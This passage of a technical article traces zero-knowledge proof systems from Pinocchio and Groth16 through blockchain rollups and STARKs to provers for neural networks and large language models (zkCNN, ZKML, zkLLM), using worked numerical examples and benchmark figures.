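Anyone who learns s can forge proofs. Suppose s is 5 and the forger uses the false witness for x = 4. Then L(5) = 94, R(5) = −14 and O(5) = 50, so P(5) = −1,366. In a finite field every number is divisible by 24, so the forger divides −1,366 by Z(5) = 24 and submits the encoding of the result as H(5). The verifier's equation holds even though no polynomial H exists. Such a system therefore needs a trusted setup, after which whoever drew s must destroy it. This was a small problem in the cloud setting that Parno and colleagues imagined, since the client could run the setup itself. On a public network, thousands of strangers rely on the same s and have to trust that it was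 destroyed.

### What Pinocchio cost

Parno and colleagues ran Pinocchio on one core of a laptop. Three of their programs show how much the work needed for a proof depended on the kind of computation.

| Program | Constraints | Running it directly | Producing the proof | Public check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 1,000 × 1,000 matrix times a vector | 1,000 | 12.4 ms | 0.9 s | 58.9 ms |
| The product of two 110 × 110 matrices | 1,343,100 | 15.5 ms | 1,127.8 s | 882.2 ms |
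| SHA-1, a hash function, on 416 bits | 23,785 | under 0.1 ms | 15.7 s | 11.1 ms |

Proving overhead is the computation needed to produce the proof divided by the computation needed to run the program. It was about 73 for the fixed matrix and about 73,000 for the product of two matrices. The fixed matrix is part of the program text, and multiplying by a known constant takes no more proving work than an addition, so each row of the matrix needs only one constraint. In the product of two matrices, both matrices are inputs, so each of the 1.3 million multiplications needs its own constraint.

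SHA-1 takes a lot of work to prove for a different reason. Hash functions and comparisons such as "is a larger than b?" work on individual bits, but a finite field has no built-in bits or ordering. The compiler has to split each number into its binary digits and add a constraint for each digit that forces it to be 0 or 1.

Checking Pinocchio's proof was faster than running the program for only three of the seven programs, and mostly when the client kept a secret key that sped up checking. Public checking, which an outside auditor needs, was faster in one configuration, taking 12.7 milliseconds against 12.9 for running the program. The verifier's work grows with the number of inputs and outputs, so checking the small matrix product took far longer than computing it.

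In *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, Groth (2016) still judged the prover's overhead orders of magnitude too high for outsourced computation. But he saw a use for such proofs when the prover has private data to protect, as in proposals for new virtual currencies.

### One prover, thousands of verifiers

A blockchain is a ledger maintained by thousands of computers, called nodes, that don't trust one another. Nodes add new entries in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, which runs programs as well as recording payments, every node repeats all the computation in each block (MPost, *Ethereum Plans Major Shift To Zero‑Knowledge Proofs For Block Validation In 2026*, 2026). The network can therefore do only as much computation as an ordinary node can keep up with. If one party proved that the computation was correct, the others would only have to check the proof. The extra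 computation needed to produce a proof may be worthwhile when it saves thousands of nodes from repeating the work, even if it would not be for a single customer. Proofs must also be small and easy to check without interacting with the prover, because every node receives them and the ledger keeps them permanently.

The first large use was for privacy. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone can follow payments from account to account. An earlier scheme for hiding them, Zerocoin, needed proofs of more than 45 kilobytes that took 450 milliseconds to check. *Zerocash* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2014) used SNARKs to reduce a whole transaction to under 1 kilobyte and the time to check it to under 6 milliseconds.

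In the simplest version of their design, a user creates a coin by choosing two random numbers, a serial number and r, paying in the coin's value, and publishing a commitment to the serial number, which r keeps hidden. The commitment joins a Merkle tree of all coins. To spend the coin, the owner publishes the serial number and proves that they know an r that, combined with the serial number, produces one of the commitments in the tree. Nodes reject any serial number that has already been used, so nobody can spend a coin twice. The proof does not reveal r, so nobody can tell which coin in the tree the owner spent. The full version also proves that the new coins are worth as much as the old one, while hiding the amounts and the recipients.

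The provider of a closed model is in a similar position to the owner of such a coin. It has published a commitment and must convince strangers of a fact about the committed contents, which it wants to keep secret.

Zerocash became the currency Zcash, which launched in 2016 with proofs of the Pinocchio type. According to Ben-Sasson and colleagues, a corrupted setup would not expose anyone's payments, but it would break soundness. Whoever held the secret could create money from nothing, and because amounts are hidden, other users might never notice. (In 2018 a Zcash cryptographer found a flaw in the published parameters that would have allowed such counterfeiting without the secret.)

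Zcash later moved to Groth16, the proof system from Groth's 2016 paper. Its proofs have three group elements instead of Pinocchio's eight, and take up 128 bytes on Pinocchio's curve. The verifier computes three pairings instead of eleven, and the prover does at most half as much elliptic-curve work. Groth proved that a pairing-based proof of this kind needs more than one element, but left open whether two could be enough. But Groth relied on a stronger assumption, that an attacker can do nothing with the curve except the standard operations on its points.

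Proofs could also save computation when privacy wasn't needed. In a rollup, an operator collects many transactions, runs them on its own machines, and posts the resulting balances to the main blockchain with one proof that it followed the rules. Every node checks that proof instead of the transactions. *Zero-knowledge proofs for Bitcoin scalability and beyond* (Virza, 2015) had already presented proofs as a way to let Bitcoin handle more traffic. Some rollups instead use a dispute protocol, in which results stand unless someone challenges them. However, *¿Qué son las ZK Proofs y por qué las Layer2 migran a ella?* (Maldonado, 2026) describes a move towards proofs among networks built on top of Ethereum.

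People in the industry call these systems "ZK rollups", although the systems need the proof to be short rather than zero-knowledge, and many do not hide their transactions. The same loose usage is common in machine learning, so an auditor who reads "ZK" in a product description should ask whether the proof conceals the weights.

### Getting rid of the secret

To avoid trusting one person with s, blockchain projects hold ceremonies in which participants, sometimes hundreds, take turns mixing their own random numbers into the parameters. Nobody can reconstruct the secret unless all of them collude. Ceremonies can take months to organise, and Groth16 needs a new setup for every circuit. Its parameters encode the constraints of one program, so fixing a bug in that program means repeating the setup.

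PLONK, which Ariel Gabizon, Zachary Williamson and Oana Ciobotaru published in 2019, needs only one setup for all circuits up to a chosen size. The setup ceremony publishes encoded powers of a secret number s and nothing specific to a program, so anyone can use them to commit to the polynomials that describe a new circuit. In the basic version, each addition takes a gate, as each multiplication does, so a matrix product needs about twice as many gates as it has multiplications. Later variants reduce the number of gates with custom gates that combine several operations. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (Carolino, Geren and colleagues, 2026) describes PLONK and its variants as a standard for building SNARKs.

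Halo 2, a system from the developers of Zcash, keeps PLONK's way of writing circuits but replaces the pairing-based commitment with one that needs no trusted setup. Zcash adopted it in 2022, and machine-learning researchers later used its software. In the version without a trusted setup, checking one proof takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, so verifiers save time by combining many checks into one.

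STARKs, which Eli Ben-Sasson and three colleagues introduced in 2018, do not use elliptic curves. Their commitments are Merkle trees over data extended with an error-correcting code, like those in Solberg's prover. Their main advantages are that they need no trusted setup and that a large quantum computer would break elliptic curves but, as far as anyone knows, not good hash functions. Their main drawback is that the proofs are large, typically tens or hundreds of kilobytes. Many rollups therefore produce a STARK first and then a Groth16 or PLONK proof that the STARK passed its check. This makes the final proof tiny but requires a trusted setup again.

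Without elliptic curves, designers could also use smaller numbers. A curve that supports secure pairings needs a prime of about 254 bits, which is too large for a processor to handle in one step. Carolino and colleagues needed 32 multiply-add instructions and 16 additions to multiply two such numbers on a graphics processor (GPU). Hash-based commitments work with much smaller primes, such as 31-bit primes, where the product of two numbers fits into one 64-bit register. Random test points must still come from a much larger set, as in Solberg's prover.

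### Proving ordinary programs

For years, a developer who wanted a proof had to write a circuit by hand or use a compiler like Pinocchio's, which unrolled every loop in advance and could not look up a position in memory that depended on the input. A proof-generating virtual machine, or zkVM, avoids these limits by using a circuit for a processor that reads the program as data, instead of a circuit for the program itself.

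1. The developer compiles an ordinary program, often written in Rust, into instructions for a simple processor.
2. The prover runs it and records the processor's state after every instruction in a long table.
3. Constraints link each row of the table to the next. If the instruction is "add", for example, the destination register must hold the sum of the two sources. Further checks ensure that each value read from memory is the one last written there.
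4. The prover cuts the table into pieces, proves each separately on its own GPU, and then proves that it has checked those proofs, repeating this until only one is left.

The last step, recursion, works best with proof systems whose proofs take little computation to check, since each check becomes a program to be proved. Groth pointed to this as a reason why small proofs matter. A virtual machine adds overhead because every instruction requires the whole processor's bookkeeping. Developers remove some of that overhead by adding special circuits for common operations, such as hashing.

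### Proving an Ethereum block

Ethereum's own blocks became the main benchmark for these machines. In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, which funds the network's development, published its targets for them in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025). A new block appears every 12 seconds and data can take about 1.5 seconds to spread, so a prover should finish within 10 seconds for at least 99 per cent of blocks. The hardware should cost no more than $100,000 and draw no more than 10 kilowatts, so that someone could run it at home. A proof should be at most 300 KiB, with no trusted setup and 128 bits of security. A 300 KiB proof is more than a thousand times the size of a Pinocchio proof, but the Foundation considers it small enough to send to every node.

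Earlier that year, the company Succinct had tested its machine, SP1 Hypercube, on 10,000 blocks using 200 Nvidia RTX 4090 cards. According to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, it proved 93 per cent of them within 12 seconds, averaging 10.3 seconds per block. By December the Foundation considered the speed problem solved. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reported that proving time had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and cost by a factor of 45, and that the best machines proved 99 per cent of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware.

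EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes an October 2026 trial on Sepolia, a test network. The trial used 16 RTX 5090 cards, eight for each of two independent programs that process blocks, and had generated more than 36,000 proofs. The 6 to 7 second figure is not directly comparable with Succinct's, because blocks on a test network may contain a different amount of work. Proving still adds a large overhead, since an ordinary computer runs the transactions in a typical block in well under a second.

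The speed came partly from reducing security margins. Many STARK-based machines open fewer places in the committed data than the proven bounds require and rely on unproven conjectures to justify doing so. Researchers have since disproved some of these conjectures, and Kadianakis warns that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might offer only 80. The Foundation asked teams to reach 100 bits without conjectures by May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. These targets conflict with the size limit because opening more places makes a proof longer.

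Ethereum does not yet depend on these proofs to validate its blocks. MPost describes a proposal that would let validators (the nodes that vote on blocks) choose to check several independent proofs instead of re-running the transactions, so that a bug in one prover would not be enough to admit a false block. In the October trial, validators still ran every transaction themselves. The Block's *It's really not just a blockchain anymore* (2026) reports that Buterin expects the upgrade planned for 2027 to be the last "normal" one before recursive STARKs and machine-checked code take over.

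### A poor fit for neural networks

On a blockchain, thousands of nodes download and check each proof, so every extra byte or millisecond is repeated thousands of times, while many users split the bill for producing the proof. A clinic that wants to check a model's reply faces almost the opposite trade-off. Perhaps two or three parties will ever check the proof of a single reply, and they could easily download several megabytes and wait a second or two, but the full bill for producing the proof is for that one reply.

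The computation is also far larger than a rollup's. Carolino and colleagues put rollup circuits at more than 2²⁷ (about 134 million) constraints. Llama 3.1 405B performs at least one multiplication per weight for each token it produces. At one constraint per multiplication, a single token would need about 3,000 circuits of that size, and a 250-token reply about 750,000. A virtual machine would need even more constraints, because it would also have to prove the instructions that fetch each weight and store each result.

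Most of the multiplications in a machine learning model belong to matrix products, and the weights are the same for every customer. Blockchain programs rarely have such a regular structure, and general-purpose provers make little use of it. In Pinocchio's tests, multiplying by a fixed matrix had a thousand times less overhead than multiplying two unknown matrices, which suggests how much this structure could save. But the fixed matrix was written into the circuit, where the verifier could read it, and changing any entry would have required a new setup. A provider with secret weights has to put them in the witness, and in a circuit like Pinocchio's each multiplication by a weight then needs its own constraint. Sumcheck avoids that overhead because it adds little work to a large matrix product.

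## How was a neural network turned into something that can be proved?

Sumcheck, like the proof systems that blockchain developers built, checks additions and multiplications in a finite field. A trained neural network doesn't fit this form directly, because its weights are fractions such as 0.7 and it applies functions between its matrix products that no short polynomial can reproduce. Much of the early work in zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML), the use of these proofs for training, testing or running models, tried to solve these two problems.

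Division in a field gives another whole number, not a fraction. Modulo 101, 1 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. A field also has no ordering, so its numbers cannot be rounded. Designers therefore compute with whole numbers that stand for fractions.

ReLU, the most common non-linear function in the networks of the 2010s, keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. Since a field has no negative numbers, designers use its upper half to represent them, so p − 8 stands for −8. ReLU is then zero on about half of the field. A non-zero polynomial has no more roots than its degree, so a polynomial that matched ReLU on the whole field would need a degree of about p/2. For a 61-bit prime, that is more than 10¹⁸.

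### A neuron in whole numbers

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the total. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and −0.5 and the inputs are 1.3 and 0.5, so that the exact total is 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66. Fixed-point arithmetic multiplies every number by a chosen scale, here 16, and rounds:

- The weights become 11 (from 11.2) and −8.
- The inputs become 21 (from 20.8) and 8.
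- The total is 11 × 21 − 8 × 8 = 167.

Each product includes the scale twice, so 167 stands for 167/256, or about 0.652. If the next layer used 167 directly, its results would include the scale three times, and after enough layers the numbers would become too large for the field. So the prover rescales by dividing by 16 and dropping the remainder, which gives 10, representing 0.625. A finer scale would bring the result closer to 0.66 but require larger numbers.

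A field has no division with remainder, but a circuit can check one. The prover adds the quotient q = 10 and the remainder r = 7 to its witness, and the circuit enforces

167 = 16q + r

This equation alone is not enough, because q = 500 and r = −7,833 also satisfy it. The circuit also needs a range check, a proof that r is one of the integers from 0 to 15. The quotient needs a range check as well. Modulo 101, both 167 and 16 × 42 = 672 equal 66, so a dishonest prover could submit q = 42 with an allowed remainder of 0, changing the neuron's output from 0.625 to 2.625. In a large field, every false quotient of this kind is at least about p/16, so limiting q to, say, 16 bits rules them all out.

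### Looking up the answer

Pinocchio would have handled the range checks and ReLU by splitting each number into bits. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) counts b + 2 circuit cells for one ReLU done this way on a b-bit number. The alternative is to list every possible input to ReLU with its output in a table, and prove that each pair the network used appears there. Each pair takes two cells, whatever the number of bits. The table for 16-bit numbers has 65,536 rows, so this method is worthwhile only if the network applies ReLU many times, as all but the smallest networks do.

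A lookup argument proves that every pair comes from the table. Suppose four neurons receive the totals −2, 3, −2 and 1, and the table covers the integers from −3 to 3. The prover commits to its pairs, and the verifier then draws a random number, say 10, which is used to merge each pair (x, y) into the single number x + 10y.

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
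| t = x + 10y | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| m, times used | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four neurons used the merged values −2, 33, −2 and 11. If a stands for each value used and t for each table entry, which the network used m times, an honest prover's numbers satisfy

Σ 1/(X − a) = Σ m/(X − t)

for every X at which the fractions are defined. The prover commits to the counts m, the verifier draws a random X, and both sides must agree there. At X = 12 the left side is 1/14 − 1/21 + 1/14 + 1 and the right side is 2/14 + 1 − 1/21, and each comes to 23/21.

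Suppose the prover claims that ReLU(−2) = 1 for the first neuron. That pair merges to 8, which adds the term 1/(X − 8) to the left side. This term is undefined at X = 8, while every term on the right is defined there whatever counts the prover supplies, so the two sides cannot be the same function. Multiplying out the denominators turns their difference into a non-zero polynomial whose degree is less than the number of lookups plus the number of table entries, and a random X is almost never one of its roots.

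The left side is the derivative of the logarithm of the product of all the factors (X − a), so cryptographers call this a log-derivative lookup, or LogUp. The overview *Lookup arguments* credits it to Ulrich Haböck (2022). In a field with p elements, p copies of the same term add up to zero, so a prover could hide a false value by using it exactly p times. Miden's *LogUp*, the documentation of one working system, therefore requires fewer values than the field has elements. For the 31-bit primes of recent provers, that limit is about two billion lookups, which a large model can reach.

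Lookups predate this method, and Halo 2 used an older kind. According to Fractalyze's *LogUp-GKR*, designers have since settled on two approaches that perform almost identically, the log-derivative sum checked with GKR and a scheme called Lasso. Soukhanov's *Logup* (2025) reduced the work further by removing a commitment that earlier versions needed when a large computation looks up values in a small table, as quantised networks do.

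### Networks designed to suit the proof

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017), which describes itself as the first proof system for neural networks, avoided tables by replacing ReLU with squaring. A network of matrix products and squares is already a layered arithmetic circuit, and GKR works through a circuit layer by layer. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives this match as the reason so many later systems also build on sumcheck.

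In SafetyNets, the client sends a batch of images and the server returns the scores that enter the final softmax. The client computes the softmax itself. The two parties then work back from the scores to the images, running one sumcheck for each matrix product and one for each squaring step. Because the client has the weights, it checks every claim about a weight matrix without the server's help.

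Ghodsi and colleagues tested the scheme on a laptop processor. A network with two convolutional layers read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images, with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Another, with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, identified speech sounds in the TIMIT recordings with about 75 per cent accuracy. The best result they cite, from nine networks combined, was 81.5 per cent. Proving added 5 per cent to the server's running time for the speech network. The client checked the result 8 to 82 times faster than it could have run the network, with the largest savings on the largest batches, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes. The overhead was small because the product of a 2,000 × 2,000 weight matrix and a batch of 2,048 inputs takes about 8 billion multiplications, while the sumcheck for that product takes on the order of 8 million operations.

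No later system has made proofs appear to need so little computation, but SafetyNets had advantages that a commercial provider's customer lacks. The client knew all the weights, so the scheme needed no commitment and hid nothing. The client also interacted with the server during the proof, and its chance of accepting a false result was below 2⁻³⁰, which is low enough in that setting. If a Fiat–Shamir transform removed the interaction, however, a cheating server could make a billion attempts offline.

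Squaring also made values grow quickly, because SafetyNets never rescales them and each squaring step squares the scale. When Ghodsi and colleagues raised the scale of inputs and weights from 4 to 16, the network's validation error on a version of MNIST with noisy backgrounds fell from 18.8 to 3.6 per cent. But at a scale of 64, values reached 5.6 × 10²¹, far above the limit of 1.15 × 10¹⁸ for their smaller prime, 2⁶¹ − 1. Five squaring layers with an input scale of 16 would take the scale to 2¹²⁸, too large even for their larger prime, 2¹²⁷ − 1, and modern networks have dozens of layers. Later provers kept the sumcheck for matrix products, replaced squaring with bit decompositions or lookup tables, and committed to the weights, so that they could handle networks already trained for other purposes.

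Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *zkCNN*, took the next step for convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognising images. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. ARPA Network, a blockchain company, explains in its guide to zkCNN that this amounts to multiplying polynomials. In one dimension, take the signal (1, 2, 3) and the filter (4, 5):

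(1 + 2x + 3x²)(4 + 5x) = 4 + 13x + 22x² + 15x³

The two middle coefficients are the weighted sums where the filter fully overlaps the signal (13 = 1 × 5 + 2 × 4 and 22 = 2 × 5 + 3 × 4). Computers multiply long polynomials with the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which takes about n log n steps for n numbers. Liu and colleagues designed a sumcheck for the FFT in which the prover's extra work is proportional only to n, so for large n it is less than the work of computing the transform. For ReLU, they split numbers into bits.

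Liu and colleagues tested zkCNN on VGG16, a network with 15 million weights and 16 layers that sorted 32 × 32 pixel images from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories with 90.3 per cent accuracy. Producing a proof for one image took 88.3 seconds, and checking the 341-kilobyte proof took 59.3 milliseconds. Unlike SafetyNets, zkCNN kept the weights secret. The team reported a 1,264-fold speed-up over existing schemes, but this was relative to their own estimate of about 31 hours for an earlier system.

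The company Polyhedra says it has since cut the proving time for VGG16 to 2.2 seconds per image on a single processor thread. According to a paper announced by IACR (2025), the association of cryptographic researchers, zkCNN and other earlier proofs for convolutional networks reveal the whole architecture, including the number and order of the layers. The paper's scheme hides the architecture too, and still proves VGG16 2.3 times faster than zkCNN when it handles 64 images together.

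### Compiling networks into blockchain circuits

A system like zkCNN needs a new protocol for each new type of layer. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) instead translated a network into a circuit for Halo 2, a general-purpose proof system, and relied on its developers for speed and security. They targeted ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories that are much harder to classify than the thumbnails of CIFAR-10.

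They used versions of MobileNet v2, a network small enough for a phone, with 8-bit weights. Halo 2 arranges a circuit as a grid, and the researchers defined one type of row that computes a whole dot product at once. A table handled both the last part of rescaling and a ReLU clipped to between 0 and 255. Each layer normally has its own scale and would need its own table, so they approximated every scale by a fraction with the same denominator and reused one table. They also left out the final softmax and returned the raw scores.

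The best version placed the correct category among its top five guesses for 79.2 per cent of images. Proving one image took 2,457.5 seconds, about 41 minutes, on a rented server with 128 processor threads. The proof was only 5,952 bytes long, but checking it took 10.27 seconds. The smallest version took 163.2 seconds to prove and 0.74 seconds to check, and its accuracy was 59.1 per cent. The proof was useful because it kept the weights secret. It did not save the verifier work, since a phone runs such a network in a fraction of a second.

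Those times also exclude the commitment. Without it, a proof shows that the prover knows some weights that give this output, but not that they are the weights it published. Kang and colleagues found that hashing the weights inside the circuit took about as much work as proving the network. They estimated that a proof with the commitment would cost roughly 17 US cents per image for the smallest version. Google charged $1.50 per thousand images for its commercial vision service, so proving every answer would have cost about a hundred times as much as the service. Kang and colleagues proposed that customers demand proofs for only a random sample of answers.

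Kang and colleagues also claimed that their system was at least ten times faster than zkCNN, but they could not get zkCNN to run and estimated its time by scaling the published figure for its largest network.

### The ZKML compiler

The same group then automated the translation. ZKML, a compiler Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, takes a trained TensorFlow model and searches for the circuit that is fastest to prove, simulating many possible layouts and estimating the proving time of each. The best choice for one layer depends on the rest of the network. In their example, a grid of about a million rows with room to spare should handle a single ReLU by splitting its input into bits, while a grid with 262,144 ReLUs should probably use a lookup table. Halo 2 requires the number of rows to be a power of two, so one row too many can nearly double the proving time. When the compiler could not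 choose among alternative circuits for the same operation, proving took up to 24 times as long.

Chen and colleagues also added the operations that convolutional systems lacked, including softmax. A table for softmax would need a row for every possible list of scores, so the compiler computes it in steps. It subtracts the largest score from all of them, looks up each exponential, adds up the exponentials and divides each by the sum, checking the division with a remainder as in the neuron above. The compiler also puts Freivalds' check for matrix products into the circuit, so that the prover can compute the products outside the circuit.

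| Model | Weights | Operations per run | Proving | Checking | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 8,100 | 0.4 million | 2.45 s | 6.7 ms | 6.6 KB |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 280,900 | 82 million | 52.9 s | 11.8 ms | 15.7 KB |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 15.2 million | 628 million | 637 s | 9.6 ms | 12.1 KB |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 3.5 million | 602 million | 1,226 s | 17.7 ms | 17.7 KB |
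| Twitter's ranking model | 48.1 million | 96 million | 359 s | 22.4 ms | 6.8 KB |

Chen and colleagues ran MobileNet on a server with 64 threads and the other four networks on one with 32. Proving time follows the number of operations more closely than the number of weights, so Twitter's model took less time than VGG16 despite having the most weights in the table. For the three networks where they measured accuracy, the fixed-point version was within 0.01 percentage points of the original.

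The time to check a proof for MobileNet fell from seconds to milliseconds mainly because the compiler could use a pairing-based commitment. This commitment needs a trusted setup, but more than 75 people had already taken part in one that works for any circuit of up to 2²⁸ rows. With Halo 2's original commitment, which needs no trusted setup, checking a proof for the same network still took 3.34 seconds.

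On VGG16, zkCNN was still the faster prover, taking 88.3 seconds against ZKML's 584.1 on similar hardware. Chen and colleagues claim the lead in proving time by comparing zkCNN's VGG16 with ZKML's ResNet-18, a leaner and slightly more accurate network. That comparison is reasonable for someone free to choose the network, but a provider has to prove the model it sells. ZKML's clearer advantages were that its proofs for VGG16 were 28 times smaller and that it accepted a wider range of models. The largest was a cut-down version of the language model GPT-2, which took about an hour and close to a terabyte of memory to prove. Like zkCNN, ZKML reveals the model's architecture.

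Many developers outside universities encountered zkML through EZKL, open-source software from the startup of Penn State mathematician Jason Morton. EZKL converts a network in ONNX, a common exchange format, into a Halo 2 circuit, so a developer could add a proof to a small model without designing a circuit. According to Inference Labs' *Benchmarks*, developers can create and check proofs from the command line, or check them in a web browser or in a program on a blockchain.

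Blockchain companies had the most immediate use for such tools. Modulus Labs worked with a video game in which computer-controlled fighters compete for cryptocurrency, and wanted to prove that each fighter was the one its owner had trained (Weiss, 2023, *These researchers are terrified of A.I*). To find out how much time and memory this would take, its founders and their colleagues tested six proof systems, including Groth16, Halo 2 and zkCNN, on plain networks of fully connected layers of increasing size (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023, *The Cost of Intelligence*). The largest network had 18 million weights, according to Kudelski Security's *zkML verifiable machine learning using zero knowledge proof*.

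noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites one result from the benchmark, a small network that ran in about 0.008 seconds and took 0.6 seconds to prove with zkCNN. That is an overhead of 75, although the paper also states a ratio of 1,000. Anyone who quotes a single overhead figure from it should say which network and which prover it belongs to. Cao and colleagues ended by arguing for a prover built specially for neural networks.

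Later work has largely gone that way. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), from the group behind ZKML, argues that general circuits are too inefficient for large models and that specialised protocols adapt poorly to new ones. It splits a model into basic operations and proves each with a protocol made for it, which is up to six times faster than a general-purpose framework. Inference Labs, a contributor to EZKL, built its own toolkit, *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025), on Polyhedra's sumcheck-based prover. Others have kept Halo 2 and changed the network. *TeleSparse* sets many weights to zero and narrows the range of values that reach the non-linear functions, which shrinks the tables. It reports 46 per cent less proving time and 67 per cent less memory, with an accuracy loss of about 1 per cent.

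### Twitter's ranking model

In spring 2023 Twitter published much of the code that chose and ordered the posts in its "For You" feed. It withheld the weights of the neural network that ranks them, saying that releasing them would endanger users' privacy. On 17 April Kang proposed a way to check the ranking. Twitter would commit to one version of the network and provide proofs that this version had produced the scores for a particular user and post. Users could then verify that Twitter applied the same model to everyone, without seeing the weights or other people's data.

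Kang's group produced proofs for the network using the design Twitter had released, but they did not have Twitter's weights. The proofs showed that a network with this design but different weights had computed its output correctly. They established nothing about any feed Twitter had shown, although some press coverage, including Weiss's article, gave the impression that Twitter's own algorithm had passed a check.

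ZKML needed 359 seconds to prove one run, so proving the scores of just 50 posts for one user would have occupied a 32-thread server for about five hours. In September 2023 Kang said such proofs were too slow in practice, gave a proving time of six hours for the Twitter model, and announced a new prover, TensorPlonk, that was more than 1,000 times faster.

Even if proofs had cost nothing, proving the network's runs would have covered only part of Twitter's feed. The network predicts how a user will react to a post, and a separate formula turns those predictions into a ranking. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out, that formula was not in the released code, and Twitter published it separately. The formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. Unless the statement to be proved included the formula, Twitter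 could have proved every run of the network honestly and still changed that factor at any time.

Twitter, now called X, did not adopt the idea. ForkLog reports that Buterin later urged the company to use zero-knowledge proofs for its ranking and to publish its full code after a delay of one or two years. Kang and colleagues moved on to broader audits. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme in which a company keeps its weights and training data secret and proves the answer to an auditor's question about them, such as whether the training data contained a particular copyrighted work.

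A much smaller recommender has used proofs in the way Kang proposed. The company Giza describes a system for the news site Rekt News in which each recommendation comes with a proof that a reader's browser can check. The recommendation algorithm is public, so the proof only saves readers from re-running it themselves.

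## What did it take to prove a language model?

The ZKML compiler could already handle a small language model, but proving one run of a cut-down GPT-2 took about an hour. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny compared with the models people now pay to use. It and its successors are transformers, networks built around attention, and several features of that design make proofs harder to produce.

### What a transformer adds

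Image classifiers usually apply softmax once, at the end, where a prover can leave it out. A transformer applies softmax inside every attention layer, and later layers depend on the result, so the proof has to include it. A single lookup table for the softmax of 32 scores, with 16 bits each, would need 2⁵¹² rows.

Transformers also normalise the list of numbers for each token at several points in each layer. This means rescaling the list to a standard spread, which takes an average, a square root and a division.

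Attention scores tokens against one another, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Each of several parallel "heads" computes its own grid of scores, which has about 4.2 million entries for a text of 2,048 tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves how well a committed model performs on text chosen by an auditor. With a text of only 512 tokens and models of just over a billion weights, softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time.

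The weights also add to the prover's work. VGG16 had 15 million, while a mid-sized language model has 13 billion. The prover commits to its weights once but must open that commitment in every proof to show that it used the same ones.

Finally, a proof of one pass through the layers covers only one new token, so a long reply needs many proofs.

### A protocol for attention

In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) presented the first prover designed specifically for large language models. They had in mind a regulator who sends test prompts to a hosted model with a public design and secret weights. Like earlier researchers, they used sumcheck for the matrix products, but they added two new protocols for everything else, both designed for graphics processors.

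A GPU is fast when it can do the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, but earlier lookup arguments worked through the values largely in sequence. Sun and colleagues' protocol, tlookup, instead uses the log-derivative method, in which the prover can compute every fraction independently. The prover commits to all the fractions, and one sumcheck then establishes that the two sums agree and that each fraction is the correct reciprocal.

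The researchers also kept the tables small. A single table that rescaled a number and applied ReLU to it would need a row for every possible input, or about 4 billion rows if the quotient and the remainder each take 16 bits. They instead looked up the quotient and the remainder separately, in two tables of 65,536 rows each.

Their protocol for attention, zkAttn, deals with softmax by avoiding its division. Take a row with the scores 2, 1 and 0, for which softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves these outputs unchanged. If the prover subtracts the right number, here 2.41, the exponentials already add up to 1 and there is nothing left to divide by. The outputs are then

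exp(−0.41) = 0.664, exp(−1.41) = 0.244, exp(−2.41) = 0.090

A table of exponentials with enough precision would still be too large, so the prover splits each exponent into digits and looks up each digit separately:

exp(−2.41) = exp(−2) × exp(−0.4) × exp(−0.01) = 0.135 × 0.670 × 0.990 = 0.090

Splitting a three-digit decimal number into its digits replaces one table of a thousand rows with three tables of ten. Sun and colleagues used five digits of 16 bits each, which would take 2⁸⁰ rows to cover in a single table.

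The proof only shows that the outputs in the row add up to about 1, without proving the logarithm used to compute 2.41. Here they add up to 0.998 because of rounding. If the prover had subtracted 2.51 instead, every output would be about 10 per cent smaller, and the row would fail because it would add up to 0.903.

Because of rounding, the check must accept a small range of totals. Sun and colleagues put the error in a row at about 1 per cent, similar to the rounding error of the 16-bit floating-point numbers that models normally use. A dishonest prover could therefore scale a row up or down slightly without failing the check. That matters little for most replies, but it could change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks.

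The same protocol covers the activation functions of modern models, because GELU and its relatives depend on the sigmoid, and the sigmoid of z is the first output of softmax for the scores z and 0. For normalisation, one set of lookups scales the number down and another gives the reciprocal of its square root.

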